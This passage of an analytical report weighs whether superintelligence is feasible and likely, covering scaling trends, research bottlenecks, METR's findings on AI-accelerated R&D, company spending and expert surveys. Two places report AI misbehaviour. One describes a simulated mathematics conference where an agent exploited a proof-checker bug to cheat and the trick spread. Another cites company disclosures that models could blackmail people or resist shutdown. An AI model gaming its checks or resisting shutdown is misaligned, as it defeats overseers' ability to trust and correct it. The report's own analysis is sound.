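Whether a successful collective counts as a superintelligence depends on the definition. DeepMind's definition allows a system made up of millions of copies, while Bostrom's excludes any group that isn't a single intellect.

### What tenfold growth a year would mean

Scale is the only one of the four routes with a long enough record to extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues measure it in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. They multiply three yearly growth rates:

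- Computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times.
- Spending on computing hardware grows 2.5 times.
- Algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so that reaching a given level of performance takes a third of the computing power it took a year earlier.

Together these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10 because each figure is uncertain. A more recent estimate of 6 for algorithms would raise the total to 22.5.

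If the number of copies of an AI system that someone can run grew tenfold each year, it would grow by a factor of ten billion (10¹⁰) in ten years. For every copy they can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

Spending is very unlikely to grow at that rate for a decade, though. An industry that spent $10 billion this year and increased its spending 2.5-fold every year would be spending about $95 trillion a year in ten years, which is most of what the world economy now produces annually. Genewein and colleagues also give a more cautious calculation that assumes no growth in spending. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given AI task by a factor of at least four each year, so a task that takes $1 billion of computing now would cost no more than about $250,000 in six years and $1,000 in ten.

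Nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of effective compute will produce. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that each equal step in ability will need many times more computing than the last, in which case even exponential growth in computing would bring only steady progress. They also note that brute force has failed in almost every realistic field, including chess. Progress came from better search methods, which more computing doesn't automatically provide.

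Cheaper computing would make it possible to run more copies of a human-level system. If one AGI took a whole data centre to run at first, and the cost fell fourfold each year, the same budget would cover a million of them ten years later. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each thinking far faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the copies wouldn't all get stuck on the same problems.

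### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues against the idea that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he thinks a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have very little.

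Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Computer chips followed a similar pattern. Thorstad describes Moore's law as the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, and sustaining that pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

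This matters because of a formula that Bostrom proposed in 2014:

rate of improvement in intelligence = design effort ÷ difficulty of improvement.

If the effort put into improving a machine grows in proportion to the machine's own intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially when the difficulty of improving it stays constant, and linearly when the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom gives an example in which the difficulty falls as intelligence rises. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

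Bostrom justified the falling difficulty by supposing that computers had doubled in ability every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad's figure of 18 shows that the effort was far from constant. Thorstad also denies that ability has doubled along with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

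Thorstad also warns against extending a steep curve indefinitely. In 1960, three researchers fitted a curve to world population growth. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed long before then.

He makes a similar complaint about Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person. The example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, and one favourable case can't show that returns will stay high over many generations of machines. The comparison also relies on treating intelligence and design ability as the same thing, but some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

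### Can machines outrun harder research?

Genewein and colleagues use the same figure of 18 in their reply. Training more human researchers takes years and costs a lot. If the researchers are programs, a company can run about 20 times as many within hours by moving computers from other work. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, it could run 18 times as many at the same cost after about fifteen months. Part of that growth comes from extra spending, so the fourfold yearly fall in costs is a fairer figure. At that rate, reaching 18 times as many would take about two years.

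The historical figures also show how fast research got harder. Between 1971 and 2014, chips doubled in capacity about 21 times, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would have doubled their number, far more than the 14 per cent increase needed. Harder research alone would therefore not have slowed them down.

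Thorstad objects that ideas get harder to find because of the nature of the problem, so switching to artificial researchers can't remove the difficulty. He is right, but artificial researchers don't need to remove it if their numbers grow faster than the difficulty does. A stronger objection is that doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the number of discoveries, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to wait for the same experiments and factories.

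Waiting of this kind is an example of Thorstad's other main objection, bottlenecks. If AI makes a share p of research s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous, research still goes only ten times as fast.

The formula assumes that researchers need every kind of work in fixed proportions. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) finds that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose AI does half the work eight times as fast. With fixed proportions, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If a team can partly replace slow work with fast work, for instance by running many quick trials instead of planning each one carefully, a standard economic model gives a speedup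 of √8, or about 2.8 times.

Most of these objections concern the speed of improvement. A field can keep making discoveries even as they take more and more work, and research that a bottleneck limits to ten times its present pace is still very fast. Progress is expensive when computing must grow exponentially to produce linear gains, but chess programs passed the best human players under those conditions.

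Two of the objections could affect whether anyone reaches superintelligence at all. Physical limits would prevent it if they lay just above the human level, but the known limits seem to be far higher. Shrinking gains would also prevent it if they added up to a low ceiling, as in the series that stops at 21 per cent. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect gains to shrink, but none to expect a ceiling near the human level. The practical danger is that the next improvement might one day cost more than anyone could pay.

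### DeepMind's other bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list several more obstacles. They leave open whether each would stop progress or only slow it down.

| Obstacle | Possible way round it | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Developers may run out of good human text this decade. | Models can learn from simulations, from their own actions and from their own best answers. | Mainly the speed of scaling |
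| Money, energy and chips may not keep up with demand. | AI may earn more, and research may make it cheaper to run. | Speed, and the size of system anyone can afford |
| Large networks trained mainly on prediction may never reach AGI. | Researchers can add what is missing or find another method. | One method of building superintelligence |
| Nobody knows how to measure general ability far above the human level. | AI can help to write tests and mark the answers. | Training beyond the human level in fields without clear results |
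| Governments or the public may force a slowdown. | Economic and military competition may override them. | Whether and when anyone builds it |

Measurement is the most serious of these difficulties for the argument about extendible methods. Developers improve a system by keeping the changes that raise its scores. If the scores stop tracking ability, developers may keep raising them without making the system more capable.

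Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected to the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it. Punishment would help against cheating that other agents can recognise, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to mark work that no person or machine yet understands.

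### The abstraction barrier

Scientists have made some of their greatest advances by inventing concepts such as force, the gene or the electromagnetic field. Language models learn such concepts from text whose writers already had them. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind researchers, suggests that systems trained mainly on the products of human thought may be unable to form really new concepts. They could remember far more existing concepts than any person and combine them faster, without ever going beyond them. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier.

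Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a present-day model trained on the usual amount of text, all of it limited to scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. The model would have no calculus, no universal gravitation and no electromagnetism. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

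On this view, the rapid rise in test scores is misleading because people wrote the tests using human concepts, so a model can get full marks by mastering what people already know how to ask. Its progress up to the human level would then be little evidence of how fast it could improve beyond that level.

The thought experiment sets too high a bar. No single person went from pre-Newtonian physics to general relativity. That took many people more than two centuries, building on one another's concepts and making new measurements. Newton had only pre-Newtonian books to read, but he could experiment with prisms and use astronomers' records of the planets. A model limited to old books would lack those observations, so its failure wouldn't show whether it also lacked Newton's ability.

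A fairer test would give the model telescopes and laboratory equipment, then see whether it could make the next scientific advance rather than all of them. For example, developers could train it only on texts from before some discovery, let it run experiments, and check whether it came up with the concept that scientists needed.

The new chess concepts that AlphaZero found are some evidence against the barrier. But AlphaZero was given the squares, pieces and legal moves, so it did not have to identify the basic objects itself. The recent mathematical proofs are also less decisive than they seem, because they answer questions that people had already posed in existing terms, although a difficult proof can introduce new concepts.

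Genewein and colleagues suggest that collectives might reach superintelligence even if the barrier held each member at the human level. That would work for problems that more labour can solve, but adding members wouldn't help with problems that need a new concept if no member could form one.

They also suggest that future systems could form concepts directly from sensor data and test them by acting in the world. These systems would have to wait for the results of experiments, so research that depended on new concepts would move at the pace of laboratory work, no matter how fast the systems could think.

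Lerchner goes further, arguing that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts because only a being with experiences can connect symbols with the physical world. If he is right, no ordinary computer could discover such concepts unless computers can have experiences. This is a philosophical claim about consciousness, and nobody has shown that forming useful concepts requires consciousness. The more modest version of the argument is a good reason to doubt that present training methods are enough, but not a reason to think that no method would be, since human brains form new concepts from what people see and do.

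### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

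Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration.

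These figures are uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The scores cover tasks with clear answers, and METR doesn't know how closely they track ability at messier work. Readers can't check the main conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

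Some of the missing evidence bears directly on Thorstad's objections. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several possible curves with past results and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, a type of new method that people can invent without recursive improvement. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

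In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and hadn't seen the unredacted report. The result depends heavily on whether each gain in research speed leads to another of similar size. A single speed-up measured over about a year can't show whether that will happen, for the same reason that Thorstad rejects the example of Turing.

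According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could. So AI can speed up research considerably while people still do some of the most important work. If a fifth of the work needed people and AI didn't speed that part up at all, then under the fixed-proportions formula research could never go more than five times as fast, however good AI became at the rest.

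## What do the stated aims and the money behind them show?

AI systems improve only as long as someone pays for the work. AI Impacts argued in 2022 that people would keep paying until superhuman AI exists, but gave no figures. The largest technology companies have since published a good deal about what they want to build and how much they are spending on it.

### Who is trying to build it

People have been trying to build generally intelligent machines since AI got its name. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They proposed to work from the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", and they thought ten people could make a significant advance on part of the problem in one summer. OpenAI co-founders Brockman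 and Sutskever quoted the same conjecture in *The OpenAI Mission* when they explained why OpenAI needed a new legal structure to raise more capital.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a higher standard than matching a typical person. OpenAI said it would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. OpenAI's more recent *Built for broad benefit* lists giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" among the company's aims.

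*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the companies' definitions and describes Google DeepMind's aim as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes an "Economic Turing Test" for it. An AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the work without revealing that it is an AI and the employer decides to hire it. AI becomes transformative when it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it wants to move towards millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last for weeks (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has also named AGI as its goal.

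Other organisations say they are aiming for superintelligence. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has promised to work on a safe superintelligence and no other product. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted everyone to have a personal one. Two months later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point on the way to artificial superintelligence. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence".

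Some of these organisations attach conditions to their aims. Suleyman wants only systems that stay under human control, and has said that Microsoft would stop developing one that might escape it. Safe Superintelligence plans to advance as fast as possible while keeping its safety work ahead of its systems' abilities. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. At Anthropic, a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board. According to news reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), the company also told investors that its models could blackmail people, resist being shut down or create "existential risks".

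OpenAI made the most specific promise, saying in its charter that it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites this clause as evidence that the company's structure gives it good incentives. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI, as heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports. *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), an anonymous article, counts two mentions of AGI in the new principles, down from twelve in the charter, and notes that the promise to stop competing is missing.

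### Do they mean it?

Talking about AGI helps companies attract investors and staff whether or not they expect to build it, and each company can choose a definition that suits its business. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profit depends on sales and costs as well as capability, so OpenAI could meet that standard with a system much less capable than a typical person, or miss it with one as capable as any scientist. The companies needed a definition because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

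Companies also talk less about superintelligence to shareholders. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted mentions of the word in the companies' statements on their third-quarter 2026 results and found none from Amazon or Google. Amazon's managers justified their spending by the growth of its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies. Spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI therefore doesn't show that a company's managers expect superintelligence.

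The spending still pays for much of what a serious attempt to build superintelligence would need. The chips used to answer customers' questions today can also run experiments or train larger models. Researchers who expect superintelligence can use computers that others bought for more ordinary reasons.

### What is human labour worth?

AI Impacts argues that superhuman AI should be worth at least as much as the global labour market. The world economy produces very roughly $120 trillion a year. The International Labour Organization estimates that a little over half of the world's income goes to people for their work, including the self-employed. At 52 per cent, labour income would be about $62 trillion a year.

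Suppose that machines do a share s of this work, measured by pay, and that their makers charge a fraction p of what people would have earned for it. The makers' revenue is

R = $62 trillion × s × p.

If machines do a tenth of the work at a quarter of the price, then

R = $62 trillion × 0.10 × 0.25 = $1.55 trillion a year,

and the customers save another $4.65 trillion. If running the machines costs $1 trillion, the makers still keep $550 billion. At Mann's threshold of half of all work by pay, the same price would bring in $7.75 trillion.

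Each additional task a machine can do is worth money, so companies have a reason to keep improving their systems long before they reach AGI. They don't have to believe in a distant goal and finance it for decades without income.

The $62 trillion shows the scale of the market rather than what anyone will earn. It values work at today's wages, but the price of a task falls once machines can do it cheaply. For example, nobody now pays for arithmetic at the rate human computers earned in 1936. Lower prices can also lead people to buy much more, so the total may rise or fall. Physical work also makes up a large part of the figure, and robots are still poor at most of it.

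The makers' share is even less certain. Genewein and colleagues expect at least the cognitive work that today's AI systems can do to become a commodity, with customers able to switch suppliers. They cite estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, or thirteenfold by another estimate. In the example above, a tenfold fall in price would cut the makers' revenue from $1.55 trillion to $155 billion unless customers bought more. Competition could give nearly all the benefit to customers, who don't decide whether to build the next system.

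So far, AI companies have sold enough extra work to make up for lower prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its total revenue rose by more than $5 billion.

The labour-market argument also gives a much better reason to build AI that matches people than AI that surpasses them. A company that wants its invoices processed doesn't need superhuman intelligence. To explain why anyone would pay for superintelligence, the argument has to include work that people can't do at any wage, such as curing diseases no one has been able to cure, or the advantage of having better systems than a rival. These are plausible motives, but labour income doesn't measure them. It may also be hard to stop at the human level, because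 a system that matches people at the tasks it does worst will probably be far better than people at others.

### How much companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald calculates that their plans for the whole year total between $720 billion and $740 billion, and thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Lee's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* forecast only that big technology companies would spend more than $500 billion in 2026. Not all of the money is for AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the quarter, for example, about $51 billion went to its cloud division.

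The plans for the next few years are larger still. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If companies complete 183 gigawatts of data centres in the United States by 2032 and start on further projects, they will invest about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.6 per cent of American GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on its canal, railway, electricity, motorway or telecommunications booms. Developers may not finish everything they have planned.

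All this spending has had surprisingly little effect on the American economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Some of that would have happened anyway, so Furman counts only the part above the earlier trend, about 1.3 per cent of GDP. He assumes that three-quarters of it goes on imports, mostly computers, which add nothing to American output. That leaves

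1.3 × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3 per cent of GDP.

Furman also ran the spending through the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which accounts for effects such as higher interest rates, and again found that it had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. Including the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6 per cent.

These figures cover spending on building AI, not the work that AI does. Furman sees some signs that AI is making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, also finds small effects on productivity and jobs, and reports that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. The enormous gains in the labour-market argument are therefore still a prediction.

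### How much customers are paying

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than AI's effect on the economy. Lee reports that in 2025 OpenAI expected to take in more than $13 billion and Anthropic about $4.7 billion. By July 2026 their combined annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached $100 billion. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

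$100 billion a year is only about 0.16 per cent of the world's labour income. It shows that companies and consumers will pay a lot for machines that do part of people's work, but not how much they would pay for machines that do the rest.

Anthropic's accounts show how expensive this growth is. Nolan reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But the growth rate fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the high price of computing rented at short notice, and also on $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

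Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. It had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The commitments make sense only if the company expects to grow for years or can raise a lot more money.

Investors have been willing to provide the money. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Rhodes in *Anthropic confidentially files S-1 with SEC*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) lists it as one of three American companies that could go public in 2026 valued at more than $1 trillion, which no company had done on an American exchange.

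### Trying is not the same as succeeding

No amount of money would produce a perpetual-motion machine. Effort can raise the chance that someone builds superintelligence only if people are able to build it:

P(built) = P(feasible) × P(built, if feasible).

Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence is feasible can't put the chance of its being built above 60 per cent, however much companies spend. Spending can raise the chance that superintelligence is built if it is feasible, but is weak evidence that it is feasible. The spending mainly shows that many investors expect AI to be profitable over the next few years, and they may be wrong even about that.

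AI researchers have been confident before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do", but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

Funding collapsed more than once in the meantime. In 1966 a committee of American scientists reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the US government withdrew most of its support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British research council and found that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. British funding shrank as well. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in "expert systems", programs that followed rules taken from interviews with specialists. The rules were expensive to maintain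 and failed in unforeseen cases, and the market for the special computers that ran these programs collapsed in 1987.

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest historical parallel to the present effort. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason by formal logic, with many processors working at once. The planners hoped these machines would hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. The engineers built parallel logic machines, but they could do none of those things well, and ordinary computers had become so fast that few people wanted special ones. The project had money, talented staff and government support, but it used them to pursue the wrong method.

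Today's companies could be making a similar mistake. If large networks trained mainly on prediction can't reach AGI, much of the software built around them may be of little use. The computers would probably remain useful, though, because their chips are good at the arithmetic that many learning methods need, whereas the Fifth Generation's hardware suited one style of programming.

### What is different this time

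The most important difference is that machines already do much of what earlier researchers only promised. Current models hold conversations, translate and interpret pictures, which covers most of the Fifth Generation's list, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Someone making Simon's prediction today has to extrapolate much less than he did from programs that solved small puzzles, although what remains includes physical work and jobs that last for months.

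Spending is also on a different scale. The Fifth Generation project cost several hundred million dollars over a decade. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now spend that much in a few hours, before adjusting for inflation. More money lets companies try several methods at once, though it doesn't guarantee success. Effective compute has also grown steadily, so a method that was hopeless in 1985 may work now.

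The money also comes from different sources now. Early AI research depended on a few government agencies, so one bad report could end a line of research in an entire country. AI companies now earn revenue from millions of customers who want what the models can already do and won't stop paying just because AGI is late. But this revenue covers only part of the cost, and the rest comes from shareholders and lenders, who can lose confidence as quickly as a government can.

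### Could the money run out?

There are signs of financial strain. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which is the cash left after paying for operations and equipment, fell by 70 per cent in a year, from $209 billion to $62 billion. Fitzgerald notes that only Microsoft's was positive in the latest quarter. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that in 2026, for the first time, these companies and Oracle will invest more than the cash their businesses generate.

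Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in one day after announcing its results in October 2026, even though revenue at its cloud division had more than doubled. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that investors were worried about both Google's spending and slow growth in its search business. Google still said it would increase its investment significantly in 2027.

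Technology companies increasingly use outside money to keep building data centres. Developers and investment funds own the centres, banks and private lenders provide the debt, and the technology companies sign long leases. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements make the risks harder to see without removing them. Much of the debt depends on a few tenants, so the failure of one could hurt many lenders at once.

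OpenAI is a particularly large risk. Wildeford's *AI is probably not a bubble* cites projected losses of $116 billion before the company turns a profit, about five times what Uber lost at its peak. It also notes that only seven American companies have grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue within a decade. That record is now a weaker reason for doubt, since Anthropic's revenue went from less than $5 billion in 2025 to a rate of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

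A financial crash would probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. Many investors in the railways lost money, but the tracks remained and other companies used them. Data centres would leave less behind. Google says that servers and networking equipment make up about 65 per cent of its technical investment and generally last six years, so after a long slump most of the machines would be obsolete. But the published research and the researchers' skills would survive, so a later attempt would not have to start from the beginning.

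### Power, chips and restraint

Electricity supply limits what the money can build. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a 200-megawatt campus running continuously uses as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. At that rate, 183 gigawatts would supply about 155 million households, more than the United States has. Power companies would have to build generators, substations and transmission lines on a similar scale. Local people can also refuse to have a data centre nearby, and Collyns (2026), in *Data Centers*, describes the opposition in the United States as heated.

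Chip supply is another limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and no customer can force it to build factories faster. Sequoia's *AI in 2026* cites an analysis that found TSMC had raised its revenue by 50 per cent since 2022 but its investment by only 10 per cent. TSMC has good reason to be careful, because a collapse in demand would leave it with expensive, idle factories.

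Shortages are already slowing some companies down. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered computing capacity late, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. But a shortage raises prices, which gives suppliers a reason to expand and researchers a reason to use computing more efficiently. A lack of power or chips seems unlikely to hold back AI permanently, unless superintelligence needs more computing than anyone could ever supply.

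Governments could hold superintelligence back for longer by forbidding the work, as some campaigners want, and companies could do so by agreeing to stop. But whoever stops first gives up revenue and may fall behind. OpenAI tried to solve this problem in advance by promising, before it knew who would be ahead, that it would stop competing.

### Is superintelligence inevitable?

Some supporters think that no obstacle will matter in the end. Fisher and Severini trace this belief back to 1904, when the American historian Henry Adams turned the rate at which coal production doubled into a general "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to human thought and concluded that by 2025 at the latest, progress would look like "a straight line to infinity".

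The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge said in 1983 that a technological singularity was coming, though he was more certain that it would happen than how. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called it our "destiny" and dated it to the mid-2040s. He accepts that progress in every technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new technology always replaces it and improves faster. In 2021 Altman described an AI-driven future as "unstoppable". Fisher and Severini think Suleyman makes the same assumption in more academic language in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, by treating technology as a force with its own fate.

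People have evidently felt certain about this in very different circumstances, even before computers existed, so a chief executive's confidence is poor evidence that superintelligence is on its way. But this pattern doesn't show that the forecast is false. Adams was wrong about infinity by 2025, but he was right that technology would change much faster in the twentieth century than before.

Sceptics who rely on historical curves have done no better. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth under competition always levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected use to settle at about 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and rising. A curve can fit past data very well without showing when the trend will change.

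Fisher and Severini distinguish people who call the transformation certain from those who call it likely. Their criticism weakens the claim that it is certain much more than the claim that it is likely. AI Impacts calls superhuman AI only likely, so its argument doesn't depend on inevitability.

The belief can also help make itself true. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because the advantage would be so great. A company that is sure its rivals will succeed has little reason to hold back, and its rivals reason the same way. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

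When Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, the United States and Britain feared falling behind and paid for large computing programmes of their own. Fear of a rival was enough to make all three governments spend the money, but none of them got the thinking machines they had hoped for, because nobody yet knew how to build them.

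## Do critics deny the possibility, or dispute the timing and the precautions?

Most of the best-known critics accept that machines could one day surpass humans, so people who expect superintelligence are roughly right when they say that their critics only dispute the dates or want more safeguards. Their claim that almost nobody in the field thinks superintelligence impossible is less certain. At a conference in 2006, 41 per cent of those who voted said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The big surveys since then have mostly asked when machines will reach some milestone, so they are weak evidence of how many researchers think machines never will.

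### Surveys with a "never" box

Müller and Bostrom did let people answer "never" in the short questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013. They received 170 responses.

| Group | Answers | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level machines | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
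| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |

Each person gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Anyone who thought the chance would never reach a given level could tick "never". Two people (1.2 per cent) ticked "never" for a 10 per cent chance, seven (4.1 per cent) for a 50 per cent chance and 28 (16.5 per cent) for a 90 per cent chance.

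The last figure may include people who think human-level machines are likely, because someone who puts the chance that they will ever exist at 85 per cent also has to tick "never" for 90 per cent. The 1.2 per cent is a better measure of outright denial, because those two people put the chance below one in ten. In another question, though, about 18 per cent ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That is hard to reconcile with only two people denying the possibility, and some may have ticked the box in protest.

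These answers are about human-level machines. For superintelligence, Müller and Bostrom told people to assume that human-level machines would exist, then asked for the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two or thirty years. The most-cited authors gave a median of 50 per cent for thirty years. If they saw a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2050, that implies a chance of superintelligence by 2080 of at least

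0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent.

Respondents could not answer "never", so someone who thought machines would never advance beyond the human level would give the same answer as someone who expected the next step to take forty years.

The 2006 vote took place at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College fifty years after the workshop that gave AI its name. Müller and Bostrom got the unpublished results from the organisers. The audience included many prominent AI researchers, along with graduate students and a few theorists. Asked when machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence", 50 of 123 people said never, another 50 said it would take more than fifty years, and 23 expected it sooner.

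The wording probably explains part of this, since "every other aspect" could include feelings, or whatever a voter thought most human. On the same day, only 14 per cent said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Even so, 41 per cent is too many to dismiss as a few eccentrics, and many of them worked in AI.

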